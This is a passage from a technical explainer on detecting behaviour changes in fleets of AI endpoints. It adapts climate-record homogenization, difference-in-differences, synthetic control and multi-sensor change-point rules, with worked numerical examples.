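The three shifted pairs all include A, so they are not independent confirmations. If A happened to refuse unusually often in the second ten days, all three differences would rise together. When all systems are equally noisy, any two difference series that share a target have a correlation of ½. Treating the three shifts as independent would give a combined 4.8 standard errors, well above the 3.3 from comparing A with the average of its peers.

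### When two systems break together

The pattern is less clear when two systems break on the same date. The table shows how the six pairs shift in three cases. The shared change cancels in every pair, so it doesn't affect these shifts.

| Pair | A breaks by 4 | A and B both break by 4 | A breaks by 4, B by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A − C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A − D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B − C | 0 | 4 | 2 |
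| B − D | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C − D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple way to read such a table is to count how many shifted pairs each system belongs to. When only A breaks, A belongs to three and the others to one each. When A and B break by the same amount, every system belongs to two. The observer can see that the fleet has split into two groups, but not whether A and B rose or C and D fell. When A and B break by different amounts, they belong to three shifted pairs each, while C and D belong to two. The only pair that has not shifted is C and D, which suggests that neither of them changed.

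If m of n systems break by the same amount, each broken system belongs to n − m shifted pairs and each unbroken one to m. Counting shifted pairs therefore identifies the broken systems only if they are a minority. It is most misleading when a majority breaks by the same amount, because the unbroken systems then belong to more shifted pairs than the broken ones. If every broken system moves by a different amount, each belongs to n − 1 shifted pairs, and counting works as long as at least two systems haven't broken.

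The comparison needs at least three systems. With only two, a shift in either one counts once against each, so the counts don't identify which one broke.

### The pairwise algorithm in climate science

Climatologists have long used comparisons like these to correct weather records. When a station moves or gets a new thermometer, its readings may jump although the climate has not changed. Nearby stations have similar weather but seldom move on the same day. Domonkos (2021), in *Combination of Using Pairwise Comparisons and Composite Reference Series*, explains that climatologists usually test differences between neighbouring stations to neutralise the natural variation common to a region. They want to measure the shared climate, so they treat a local break as an error. Someone monitoring AI systems usually wants to find the local break, but the calculation is the same.

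Alexandersson (1986), in *A homogeneity test applied to precipitation data*, divided the rainfall at stations in south-western Sweden by a reference value, a kind of average for the surrounding stations. The significant breaks he found ranged from 5% to 25%. The method became known as the Standard Normal Homogeneity Test. Tuomenvirta (2002), in *Homogeneity Testing and Adjustment of Climatic Time Series in Finland*, sets out how it works. The user rescales the n differences or ratios so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculates for each possible date

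T(a) = a × (mean of the first a values)² + (n − a) × (mean of the rest)²

The date with the largest T is the most likely break. T is the square of the statistic Z from the previous chapter if σ is the standard deviation of the whole series. At Turku airport, the rainfall series had a maximum T of 18.1 in 1979, well above the 95% threshold. Staff had moved the rain gauge within the airport, and at the new site it caught about 8% more rain.

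A reference made from several stations is only reliable if those stations haven't changed either. When one of them breaks, the reference moves, and the test may report a break in the target. Menne and Williams (2009), in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, avoided this problem by comparing stations two at a time. Their algorithm has six steps:

1. **Choose neighbours.** For each station, the algorithm takes the 100 nearest others and ranks them by how closely their month-to-month changes match the target's. It uses about 40 of them, chosen so that at least seven have data at any time if possible.
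2. **Test every pair.** It searches each difference series by binary segmentation, using Alexandersson's test. It also undoes an earlier split if later ones make it unnecessary.
3. **Check the shape.** It fits five models around each apparent break, some with slopes, and discards the break if a steady slope describes the data better than a step.
4. **Assign the break.** Each break in a difference series first counts against both stations. The station and date with the highest count get the break, and the algorithm reduces the neighbours' counts for that date accordingly. It repeats this until no count is greater than one.
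5. **Settle the date.** Noise gives different pairs slightly different dates. The algorithm merges dates that lie within each other's margin of error. It prefers the date of a recorded event, such as a station move, and otherwise takes the most common one.
6. **Estimate the size.** Each neighbour without a break of its own in the 24 months on either side provides an estimate. The algorithm takes the median of at least three estimates and corrects the record only if they are consistent enough to exclude zero.

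In the four-system example, A starts with a count of 3 and the others with 1 each. The algorithm assigns the break to A, reduces the other counts to zero and stops. The three estimates of the break's size are all 4 points. If A breaks by 4 points and B by 2, the algorithm assigns a break to one of them first. The other still has a count of 2, so it gets a break too, which leaves C and D at zero.

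With real data, the test will miss some shifted pairs. If the true shift is 2.7 standard errors, a pair passes the 1.96 threshold only about three times in four. Counting still works with a few misses, since A would have the highest count even if the test detected only two of its three shifted pairs. This is why Menne and Williams want at least seven neighbours.

### How well the pairwise algorithm works

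Menne and Williams tested the algorithm on 1,000 simulated groups of 21 stations, with a hundred years of monthly data and up to ten breaks per station. It found 67% of the breaks, and 6.8% of its reports were false. Most of the missed breaks were smaller than half a standard deviation. When they added gradual trends to about 60% of the series, the share of false reports rose to 19.7%. The algorithm often mistook the start or end of a trend for a step, and it could hardly distinguish a trend shorter than two years from a sudden change.

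They also compared the pairwise algorithm with a test that checks the target against a weighted average of its neighbours, using smaller groups of one target and five neighbours. In one simulation, the target never changed, but each neighbour had two breaks. The pairwise algorithm correctly reported no break in the target 95% of the time, while the averaging test never did. When every station had two breaks, 8.5% of the breaks the pairwise algorithm reported were false, compared with 46% for the averaging test. The pairwise algorithm found only 37% of the real breaks, while the averaging test found 50%, but in further simulations the pairwise algorithm closed this gap once it had at least seven neighbours.

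Few fleets of AI systems will match the conditions in which the algorithm works best. Menne and Williams applied it to more than 7,000 American stations, some with records going back to 1895. An observer of AI systems may have a dozen endpoints and a few months of data, and can't wait two years after a break to estimate its size. A more practical version for live monitoring would run a CUSUM on every difference series and count the alarms involving each system over a few days. This version would keep the assignment step, but the false-alarm figures from the simulations would not apply to it.

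Another weakness is that noise can persist from one measurement to the next. *An Improved Ensemble of Land Surface Air Temperatures Since 1880* (Chan, Gebbie and Huybers, 2024) says that pairwise comparison is the most common way of correcting land temperature records, but that its original thresholds assume successive values are uncorrelated. The paper found that even the difference between two neighbouring stations is often correlated with its value in the previous month. If the correlation between successive values is 0.3, the threshold for T in a long series has to be more than 1.7 times as high, which raises the threshold for Z by about 30%. Hourly measurements of an AI endpoint may well be correlated too, because the load on a server in one hour resembles the load in the next. Subtracting a peer wouldn't remove this correlation if the two systems run on different servers.

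In *Pairwise homogeneity assessment of HadISD*, Dunn, Willett and colleagues (2014) applied the algorithm to dew points, air pressure and wind speeds as well as temperatures. Nobody appears to have published an application to AI systems, but Leshin and colleagues have come close. For several hosts of the model Kimi-K2, they calculated the distance between the answers of every pair of hosts during the same period. Each host's answers were closest to its own other answers, so the distances could be used to identify which host had produced a given sample. They suggest repeating the calculation over successive periods to see how the similarity between hosts changes, but they don't describe how to use the pairs to assign a break to one host.

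Such a step seems straightforward to add, although a distance gives less information than a difference. If host A changes, its distances from the other hosts should change while the distances among those others stay the same. But A could move from one side of B to the other and end up equally far away, so its distance from B would not reveal the change. This is unlikely to happen with several hosts at once, so with enough peers, distances should still identify the host that changed, though not the direction of the change.

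### When subtracting a peer reduces the noise

Subtracting a peer removes shared movements, but it also adds the peer's own noise. Suppose that the shared component varies from day to day with variance σc², and that each system has its own independent noise with variance σe². The target's measurements then have a variance of σc² + σe². If the observer subtracts the average of k peers, the shared component disappears and the peers add σe²/k, which leaves

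σe² + σe²/k = σe²(1 + 1/k)

This is smaller than σc² + σe² only if

σc² > σe²/k

Subtracting the average of k peers reduces the noise if the variance the systems share, σc², is greater than σe²/k, where σe² is the variance of a single system's own noise. Ten peers therefore require only a tenth of the shared variance that one peer does. The condition is equivalent to ρ > 1/(k + 1), where ρ = σc²/(σc² + σe²) is the correlation between two systems. For a single peer, this is the threshold of ½ that Menne and Williams give.

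The gain may be small for AI systems. With 200 answers a day and a refusal rate of 10%, sampling alone gives σe = 2.1 percentage points. The table shows the standard deviation of the daily value that the observer tests when the shared variation is small and when it is large.

| Series | σc = 1 point | σc = 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 2.35 | 3.67 |
| Target minus one peer | 3.00 | 3.00 |
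| Target minus the average of 3 peers | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Target minus the average of 5 peers | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Target minus the average of 10 peers | 2.22 | 2.22 |

If the shared component varies by 1 point, subtracting one peer makes the series noticeably noisier, and even using ten peers reduces the noise by only 5%. If it varies by 3 points, subtracting a single peer reduces the noise. Weather stations are much closer to the second case. In the American network, at least 90% of the neighbouring series had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the target, and at 0.8 subtracting one neighbour cuts the standard deviation by more than a third. Comparable figures for AI systems don't seem to exist, so an observer would have to estimate σc from a period in which nothing appeared to change.

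It's best to calculate the correlation from day-to-day changes instead of from the levels. Tuomenvirta gives the example of two Finnish stations 8 kilometres apart, where observers recorded cloud cover. The yearly averages had a correlation of −0.16, but the year-to-year changes had a correlation of 0.84. The levels were misleading because both series contained breaks, probably due to changes of observer. Breaks can also make two unrelated series look similar, if both series happen to shift in the same direction at about the same time.

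Peers remain necessary even when they increase the noise. The variance condition concerns ordinary fluctuations, but a new judge causes a lasting step whose cause can't be identified from the target's own series. Menne and Williams likewise treat separating local from shared changes as the main purpose of comparison, and lower noise as a side benefit. When σc is small, an observer could use the target's own series to raise the alarm and the difference series to decide whether the break is local. Some real breaks would be clear in the target's own series but too small to confirm in the difference series. The observer would then have to report them as unresolved or collect more answers from the peers.

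### Difference-in-differences

Economists and medical researchers call a version of this calculation difference-in-differences. They take the change in a group affected by a new policy and subtract the change in a comparison group over the same period. For A and B, the estimate is (16 − 10) − (14 − 12) = 4 points, which equals the shift in the difference series. Researchers usually know in advance which group the policy affected and when it began, but an observer of AI systems often has to search over both systems and dates, and so needs a stricter threshold.

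Difference-in-differences depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. For AI systems, this means that A's refusal rate would have risen by 2 points, as B's did, if A had not broken. Nobody can observe what A would have done, so the assumption can't be tested directly. The usual check is whether the difference between the two series was flat before the break.

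A short record is almost useless for this check. Suppose B's refusal rate falls by 0.3 points a day while A's stays the same. The average gap between them will be 3 points larger over the second ten days than over the first ten, although neither system has changed suddenly. With 200 answers a day, the standard error of a slope estimated from the first ten days is about 0.34 points a day, so the observer would probably not notice the drift in time. With sixty days of earlier measurements, the standard error falls to about 0.02 points a day and the drift is obvious.

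Trends are often not parallel even among weather stations. For about half of the difference series in the actual American data, the best-fitting model included a slope, though Menne and Williams think that small undetected steps explain some of these cases. At Cheesman in Colorado, the difference from the surrounding stations repeatedly rose and then fell back sharply, sometimes changing by more than 4°C in five years. The algorithm treated the falls as breaks, and removing them while leaving the slopes in place produced an impossible rise in temperature. Menne and Williams therefore corrected every break as a simple step, which absorbs the slope into the step and brings the station back into line with its neighbours. This method doesn't suit an observer who wants to know whether an AI system changed suddenly, because it would make gradual drift look like a break.

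Two series may also be parallel on one scale but not on another. If a new judge multiplies the odds of labelling an answer as a refusal by 1.2, a refusal rate of 10% rises to 11.8%, while a rate of 50% rises to 54.5%. The gap between the two systems widens by 2.8 points, which looks like a local break. Climatologists face the same choice of scale, and use differences for temperature but ratios for rainfall, because a sheltered gauge catches a certain percentage more rain rather than a fixed number of millimetres. For refusal rates, the observer can compare log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) or choose peers whose rates are close to the target's. In the four-system example, all the rates are between 8% and 16%, so the choice of scale makes little difference.

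### Choosing peers

A good peer responds to shared causes the way the target does but rarely breaks for the same reason. These requirements conflict because a peer that has more in common with the target will also share more of its breaks. Using several kinds of peer can also help locate a change. In the table, the target is a model with published weights, and the observer reaches the commercial hosts through a relay service such as OpenRouter.

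| Systems that move on the date | Most likely location of the change |
|---|---|
| Target only | This model at this host |
| Target and the same model at other hosts | The model that the hosts serve under this name |
| Target and other models at the same host | The host's machines or software |
| All commercial systems, but not a copy on the observer's own machine | The relay service |
| All systems, including the observer's own copy | The judge or another part of the measurement |

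The same weights at another host are usually the closest match, because a judge should treat the same model's answers alike wherever it runs. If the target breaks while the same model elsewhere doesn't change, the published weights can't be the cause. In December 2025, for example, the monitor run by Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the host Parasail, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Hosts with the same weights can still differ greatly in stability. In November 2025, when the Kimi-K2 host DeepInfra set off almost constant alarms, Leshin and colleagues found no changes at Moonshot, the company that created the model. Moonshot's endpoint would have been an excellent peer, while using DeepInfra as the only peer would have filled the difference series with steps unrelated to the target.

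Hosts may also change the same model at about the same time. Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, during 23 days of daily checks. A third host, Together AI, had announced that it would redirect requests for this model to its successor, DeepSeek-V3.1, from 23 January. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud made a similar swap. If most of the target's peers had switched models on the same day, counting pairs would have flagged whichever host still served the old one.

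**A sibling version**, another model from the same company, has a similar style and often runs on the same servers. Comparison with a sibling helps show whether a change affects one model or the company's whole service. But comparison with siblings alone would miss any fault in the service they share, such as the stray characters that appeared in three Claude models in August 2025.

**Another company's model** is the least likely to break for the same reason as the target. But it differs more from the target in style and refusal rate, so a new judge may affect its scores differently. Its scores are also likely to correlate less with the target's, and if they do, the variance condition requires more such peers for the same benefit.

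The measurement may limit the choice of peers. Border inputs hardly carry over between different models, and they carry over only modestly between hosts of the same model. Across 86 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.40 between hosts (95% confidence interval 2.12 to 2.72). If 5% of ordinary prompts are border inputs at a second host, about 11% of the first host's border inputs will also be border inputs there. An observer therefore has to search for new ones at every endpoint, and the search can succeed at one host of a model but fail at another. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Chauvin and colleagues found dozens at several hosts but none in 6,000 requests to DeepSeek's own endpoint.

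Comparing how far each system has moved from its own reference still reveals some shared causes. For instance, if an update to the observer's software stopped sending the temperature setting, every system would seem to change at once. But this comparison can't show how much larger one system's change is than another's, because a small change to the weights can break a tie as completely as a large one. Leshin and colleagues use one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints, which avoids the search for border inputs and makes the answers directly comparable. Each measurement takes 800 short requests, compared with 15 for border inputs.

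**A frozen local copy** is a model with published weights that the observer runs on their own machine and never changes. Its break term d(i) is zero by design, so any lasting step in its scores must come from the shared component. In the four-system example, if a frozen copy also rose by 2 points, the shared change was 2 and A broke by 4. If it rose by 6, then B, C and D broke instead. A frozen copy can also show which of two equal groups broke, or that a majority broke together.

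The same weights can give different readings on different servers, as Kaplan found, so the observer has to fix the serving software, graphics processor, sampling settings and batch size as well as the weights. The observer can then collect as many answers from the frozen copy as the machine can produce. If the noise comes only from sampling, collecting ten times as many answers from one frozen copy reduces it as much as using ten separate peers would.

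A frozen peer that resembles the target can be hard to find. If the target runs published weights, the observer can use a frozen copy of the same weights. For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, the frozen peer has to be a different and often weaker model, which makes the parallel-trends assumption less certain. A frozen model that refuses nothing is also a poor control for refusal rates, because its measured rate can't fall below zero if the judge becomes more lenient.

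An observer who is mainly worried about the judge can use a cheaper control, which is to have the judge regrade the same stored answers from the target every day. If their scores move, the judge has changed. The stored answers also match the style of the target's recent ones unless the target has changed. They do not reveal faults in sending prompts or receiving replies, but a frozen copy would if the observer's software treated it like any other endpoint.

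## How can one system be compared with the whole group at once?

Pairwise comparison becomes hard to manage as a fleet grows. Twelve systems form 66 pairs and 40 form 780, and each pair's difference series adds another chance of a false alarm. An observer can instead compare each system with a summary of the whole group.

### One provider against the pooled answers of the rest

Stability Monitor, the system built by Leshin and colleagues, compares providers that serve the same model. It turns every short answer into an embedding, or list of numbers. One measurement of an endpoint, which they call a fingerprint, is therefore a cloud of points for each prompt. The energy distance between two clouds is

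E = 2 × mean distance between the clouds − mean distance within cloud 1 − mean distance within cloud 2

Suppose each embedding is a single number, with two answers at 0 and 2 in the first cloud and two at 5 and 7 in the second. The distances between the clouds are 5, 7, 3 and 5, an average of 5, and the distance within each cloud is 2. The energy distance is twice the average between the clouds minus the distance within each, or 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. With unlimited answers it would be zero only if both clouds had the same distribution, so it also changes when answers become more or less varied around the same average. The monitor adds up the energy distances for all the prompts.

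The monitor tracks a single endpoint by comparing each new fingerprint with a baseline and accumulating the evidence with e-values. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

The monitor pools the fingerprints of all providers except the target over the same period and calculates the target's distance from this pool. It does the same for every provider and divides each distance by the median distance. A provider with a ratio of 2 is twice as far from its pool as the median provider.

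In a simplified example of how the ratio behaves, a single number represents each host's answers, and the gap between one host's number and the average of the other four represents the energy distance.

| Host | Value at first | Ratio at first | Ratio if A rises by 5 | Ratio if all rise by 5 | Ratio if A, B and C rise by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
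| C | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

At first, the average of the hosts other than A is 9.75, so A's gap is 1.25, which is also the median gap. If A alone rises to 16, its gap grows to 6.25, which is 2.5 times the new median gap. If all five hosts rise by the same amount, the gaps and their ratios to the median stay the same. Dividing by the median also cancels any change that multiplies all the gaps by the same factor.

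A's gap grew fivefold, but its ratio grew only two and a half times, because A belongs to the other hosts' pools and its break also doubled the median gap. This matters less in a larger fleet, where each host makes up a smaller part of the pool. When three of the five hosts change, D has the highest ratio even though it hasn't changed. Leshin and colleagues expect an update that reaches providers at different times to appear as a sequence of spikes. By this arithmetic, the early adopters would stand out first and the late adopters afterwards.

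The ratio describes a provider's position on one day. A provider that has always been unusual has a high ratio every day, so an observer trying to detect a change needs to look for a sudden shift in the daily ratios. Leshin and colleagues plot these ratios on a public website, but their paper gives no alarm threshold or false alarm rate. Their tests with planted changes compared one endpoint with its own past, so they don't show how well the ratio works.

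Another difficulty is that pooling gives answers from erratic hosts the same weight as those from Moonshot, the company that made Kimi-K2. DeepInfra, for example, triggers almost constant alarms for that model. An observer who regards Moonshot's endpoint as the reference would do better to compare the other hosts with it directly.

### One map for all systems and dates

Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, place every system at every date on a single map called the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS). On each date, every system answers the same questions several times. The method embeds the answers and averages the embeddings for each question, which gives each system one table per date, with one row per question. The distance between two tables is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries.

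The method calculates this distance for every pair of tables, including tables from different dates. Classical multidimensional scaling then gives each table a point in a space of a few dimensions, so that the distances between points match the calculated ones as closely as possible, much as one could draw a map of towns from a list of the distances between them.

To test one system, Bridgeford and Helm measure how far its point moved between two dates. In a permutation test, they then shuffle the system's answers between the two dates and place each shuffled version on the existing map to see how far noise alone would move the point.

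A second test checks whether a whole group of systems has moved. It uses the energy distance between the group's points on the two dates, and each shuffle swaps the dates of a random selection of systems. It takes much less computation because it reuses the same map for every shuffle.

The test for one system compares it only with its own past, but including the other systems helps by making the map more stable. In simulations with a small change, 10 questions and 25 answers to each, power rose from 55% with 2 systems to 90% with 100. Even with 5 systems, the test detected the change nearly four times as often as a standard test that ignores the other systems.

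Its weakness in these simulations was a false alarm rate of 5% to 10%, when the intended rate was 5%. Shuffling a system's answers changes its distances from all the other systems, which disturbs the map used for the test. Bridgeford and Helm therefore tried a version that draws the map from half the answers and tests the other half. The table shows simulations with 25 systems and 10 questions.

| Answers per question | False alarms, original test | False alarms, split answers | Power, original test | Power, split answers |
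|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7–10% | 4–5% | 83% | 68% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% | 91% | 78% |
| 50 | 7% | 5–6% | 97% | 94% |

In the simulations that measured power, about half the systems changed. The unchanged systems set off false alarms about as often as when no system changed, which is good evidence that changes in peers barely distort the test.

A change confined to a few questions is harder to find, unless the change to each is larger. The split test detected a change 79% of the time when it affected all the questions, but only 6% of the time, hardly more often than chance, when a change of the same size affected about one question in twenty. When that single question changed about 4.5 times as much, making the total change the same as when all the questions changed, the detection rate was 80%, so a few well-chosen questions can work as well as many.

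Bridgeford and Helm also applied their tests to 99 imitations of members of the US Congress. Each imitation used the same small language model, Ministral-8B, with access to one member's tweets. For every question, the software retrieved the two most relevant tweets that the member had posted by a given date and asked the model to answer in the member's voice. The researchers repeated this at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, with 100 questions each on public health, general politics, and sweets and chocolate.

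Answers about public health changed most after Covid-19 arrived, as they should if the tests respond to real events. The four clearest shifts all fell in the first two years of the pandemic. Shifts tended to be larger in half-years closer to April 2021, the middle of this period (rank correlation 0.51, p = 0.014). The correlation was 0.34 (p = 0.11) for general politics and 0.01 for sweets. The group analysis ranked the periods almost identically when repeated with three other embedding models.

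This is one event in one unusual fleet, and the change was shared, since the tweets changed for everybody while the underlying model stayed the same. Bridgeford and Helm used control questions about sweets, whereas someone looking for a change in a single system would use control systems. The imitations changed to some extent on all three topics, so the test for one system would have flagged many of them without showing that any had changed more than its peers.

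An observer could add the missing step, which Bridgeford and Helm don't try, by subtracting the peers' average movement on the map from the system's own. If system A moves 3 units right and 1 up while its peers move on average 1 right and 1 up, A has moved 2 units right relative to them. The shuffles would then have to include the peers' answers too, because noise in those answers would affect the result.

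The map can also miss a change that only makes answers more or less varied, as a different sampling temperature might, because it uses the average of the answers to each question. Stability Monitor's energy distance responds to such changes and needs 800 requests per measurement, while a map based on 100 questions with 25 answers each needs 2,500. Generating the answers for the Congress study took about 126 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

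### Synthetic control

Averaging a target's peers assumes that they all resemble it equally. Synthetic control instead chooses a weight for each peer so that the weighted average follows the target as closely as possible before a known event. The weights are usually at least zero and add up to one. According to *Assessing the causal effect of binary interventions from observational panel data* (2018), Abadie and Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003, and Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller developed it further in 2010. Researchers usually use it to estimate what would have happened if, for example, a region had not adopted a policy.

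The method is useful when a shared change affects some AI systems more than others. Suppose peer B gives short answers, peer C gives long ones, and a new judge starts penalising long answers on day 4.

| Day | B | C | Target | ¼B + ¾C | Average of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 88 | 84 | 84 | 80 |
| 2 | 76 | 84 | 82 | 82 | 80 |
| 3 | 72 | 92 | 87 | 87 | 82 |
| 4 | 72 | 76 | 75 | 75 | 74 |

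A mix of one quarter B and three quarters C matches the target exactly on the first three days and still matches it on day 4, so the target's fall from 87 to 75 needs no local explanation. With the plain average, the same fall looks like a local break of 2.7 points, because the target's gap from that average shrinks from about 3.7 points to 1. If the target had scored 71 on day 4, the weighted mix would have shown a local break of 4 points.

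The weighted mix works only if the relationship between the target and its peers stays the same. A theorem in *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods* (2021) guarantees that suitable weights exist if the target and its peers are stable, the peers are similar enough to one another, and together the peers cover whatever makes up the target. If peer C breaks by 4 points in the example, the mix moves by 3 points and the target seems to break by 3 points in the opposite direction. An observer can check whether the result depends on a single peer by leaving out each peer in turn and refitting the weights.

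A good match on past scores may also be accidental. *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods* (2019) points out that matching on outcomes alone doesn't ensure similarity in any other respect. An observer worried that a judge favours long answers could choose weights that also match the target's answer length.

### Behaviour that no mix of peers reproduces

In *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, Lei You (2026) applies the same idea to answers instead of dates. Every model receives the same prompts, and a program converts each answer to a number. The peers' convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of their responses, again with weights that are at least zero and add up to one. The method finds the point in the hull closest to the target's responses. The remaining difference is the peer-inexpressible residual (PIER), the part of the target's behaviour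 that no fixed mix of peers reproduces.

Suppose peer B scores 0.2 and 0.8 on two prompts, and peer C scores 0.8 and 0.2. A target that scores 0.5 on both prompts differs from each peer by 0.3 on average, but an equal mix of B and C matches it exactly, so its residual is zero. A target that scores 0.8 on both also differs from each peer by 0.3 on average. The closest mix of B and C still scores 0.5 on both, so its residual is 0.3. Average distances to individual peers can't distinguish these two targets.

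The method fits the weights on one set of prompts and measures the average size of the residual on another, because weights fit the data used to choose them better than they fit new data. In the main test with language models, five older systems (BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) judged whether sentences were positive or negative while a varying share of the words was hidden. An exact copy of DistilBERT had a residual near zero throughout, as expected. A fine-tuned version diverged sharply only when many words were hidden, so a monitor that used only ordinary sentences might have underestimated the difference.

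The paper also proves that matched prompts are essential. If each model has answered its own selection of prompts, no amount of data is enough in general to tell whether the target is unique, because a group where it is unique can produce the same records as a group where it is fully replaceable. Logs of ordinary traffic therefore can't replace sending the same probes to the whole fleet.

Adding peers can make a target look less unusual. A later version of the paper by Lei You limits this claim to the distance on the prompts used for fitting. On new prompts, extra peers usually have the same effect, but this isn't guaranteed.

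PIER measures uniqueness at one time, and a model can be unique without having changed. To detect a change, an observer has to repeat the measurement with the weights from before the suspected break, because refitting them each time could hide it. Suppose the target's scores in the example move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.35 and 0.65. A mix of three quarters B and one quarter C reproduces the new scores, so the refitted residual is still zero. With the old equal weights, the residual is 0.15 on each prompt.

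The observer also needs a test that remains valid when repeated. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (van Meer and Koning, 2025) provides one for synthetic control, which ranks each new residual among those from before the event. Suppose there are nine earlier residuals and nothing has changed. The next residual is equally likely to take any of ten places in the ranking, so it falls below all nine with probability 1/10. If it does, the second new residual has eleven possible places, two of which are below the original nine, so its probability of falling below them is 2/11. If that one does too, the probability for the third is 3/12.

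Before each new residual, a gambler can bet half their wealth at fair odds that it will fall below all nine earlier residuals. Three wins in a row multiply the gambler's wealth by 5.5, 3.25 and 2.5, or about 45 altogether. This passes the threshold of 20 for a false alarm limit of 5%, so three such residuals in a row are enough for an alarm. The nine earlier residuals should come from dates that the observer didn't use to fit the weights, because residuals on fitted dates tend to be too close to zero.

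Van Meer and Koning assume that the date of the event is known and that it doesn't affect the peers, so their method suits an announced update to one system better than a search for unannounced ones. The ranks are equally likely only if the order of the residuals carries no information. When successive values are strongly correlated, false alarms become too frequent, though handling the data in blocks reduces the problem.

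### The maximum and the sum of many series

Statisticians have studied a related problem with networks of sensors, in which an event changes the readings of some sensors and nobody knows which. In an AI fleet, each system would correspond to a sensor, and its scores to the readings. The observer calculates a CUSUM or a similar statistic for each system and has to combine these statistics into one decision.

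The simplest rule raises an alarm when the largest statistic passes a threshold. Another, proposed by Yajun Mei, adds up the CUSUMs of all the series and compares the total with a threshold. Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, compared these rules with their own mixture rule. They simulated 100 independent series and set every rule to give one false alarm in about 5,000 measurements. The table shows the average number of measurements needed to detect a rise of one standard deviation.

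| Series that change | Maximum | Sum of CUSUMs | Mixture rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The maximum detects a change twice as fast as the sum when one series changes, but less than half as fast when all of them do. After a break of this size, each measurement adds about half a unit of evidence to a changed series. The threshold for the maximum was 12.8, which one series reaches after about 26 measurements, however many others have changed. The sum's threshold was higher, at 88.5, because noise in 100 unchanged series produces a large total. A single changed series takes a long time to raise the sum to that threshold, but when all 100 change, they add about 50 units with every measurement.

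The mixture rule shrinks weak evidence before adding it up. It assumes in advance that some share p₀ of the series will change, and replaces the evidence x from each series with

log(1 − p₀ + p₀ × exp(x))

With p₀ = 0.1, weak evidence of 1 shrinks to 0.16, while strong evidence of 10 shrinks only to 7.7. Unchanged series therefore add little noise to the total. The rule was the fastest of the three in every row except the first. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016) describes a similar approach, which filters out the series that seem unchanged and adds up the rest.

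The sum appears to do better in theory than in these simulations. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) cites a proof that, whichever sensors change, the sum of CUSUMs is asymptotically optimal, meaning optimal in the limit as false alarms become extremely rare. In the simulations, even at one false alarm in 5,000 measurements, which is less than one in 13 years of daily probes, the sum was far slower to detect a change in a single series.

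The sum is still useful when systems change at different times. Mei's rule lets each series break on its own date, while the mixture rule assumes that all the changed series break at the same time. Mei's rule would therefore be a better fit for a provider that updates its endpoints over several days.

On raw scores, neither the maximum nor the sum can distinguish a local break from a shared change. For example, a stricter judge would shift every series, and both rules would raise an alarm. Small shared fluctuations are also a problem, because the false alarm rates are calculated for independent series. If 100 series have pairwise correlations of only 0.1, the standard deviation of their total is 3.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so the sum would raise far more false alarms than intended.

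An observer can remove most shared movement by subtracting the fleet's median change from each system's change every day. In the earlier four-system example, refusal rates rose by 6, 2, 2 and 2 points. Subtracting the median rise of 2 leaves 4, 0, 0 and 0. The observer can then apply the maximum rule to these remainders to look for one system that has departed from the rest. A few changed systems have little effect on the median, but this method, like counting pairs, fails if most of the fleet changes together.

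### Comparison with the pairwise method

The table compares the methods for a fleet of 12 systems. In the last two rows, the observer has already subtracted the fleet's median change.

| Method | Comparisons | Effect of a changed peer | Can it name the changed system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 66 difference series | Small while changed systems are a minority | Yes, by counting shifted pairs |
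| Distance from the pool | 12 ratios | Alters one eleventh of the target's pool, and possibly the median | Usually, if its ratio jumps |
| Shared map | 12 tests, or 1 for a group | Small, because each test uses the system's own past | Yes, but a shared change flags every system, and the group test names none |
| Synthetic control | 1 series per target | Creates a false break equal to the peer's weight times its break | Not from one series, because a peer's break looks the same |
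| Maximum rule | 1 statistic from 12 series | Small while changed systems are a minority | Yes, the one with the largest statistic |
| Sum rule | 1 statistic from 12 series | Can trigger the alarm itself | No |

The pairwise method needs the most comparisons, but it needs no extra answers from the systems, and a computer can calculate 66 differences almost instantly. Its main drawback is that testing so many series continuously requires a stricter threshold. An observer can avoid much of that added strictness by monitoring 12 median-adjusted series with the maximum rule and examining the pairs only after an alarm. The observer can then use the pairs to check which system changed, concentrating on the few dates around the alarm.

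Synthetic control is most useful when no single peer resembles the target, which is likely for a closed model available from only one company. The pooled ratio suits an open model with many hosts. With fewer than about five hosts, the target's own break distorts the median so much that it is safer to compare hosts directly in pairs.

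## How are false alarms kept down?

Some false alarms come from noise that crosses a threshold. Others come from a real change in something other than the target, such as the judge, a relay service or a peer. Stricter thresholds reduce only the alarms caused by noise.

### Many systems, pairs and dates

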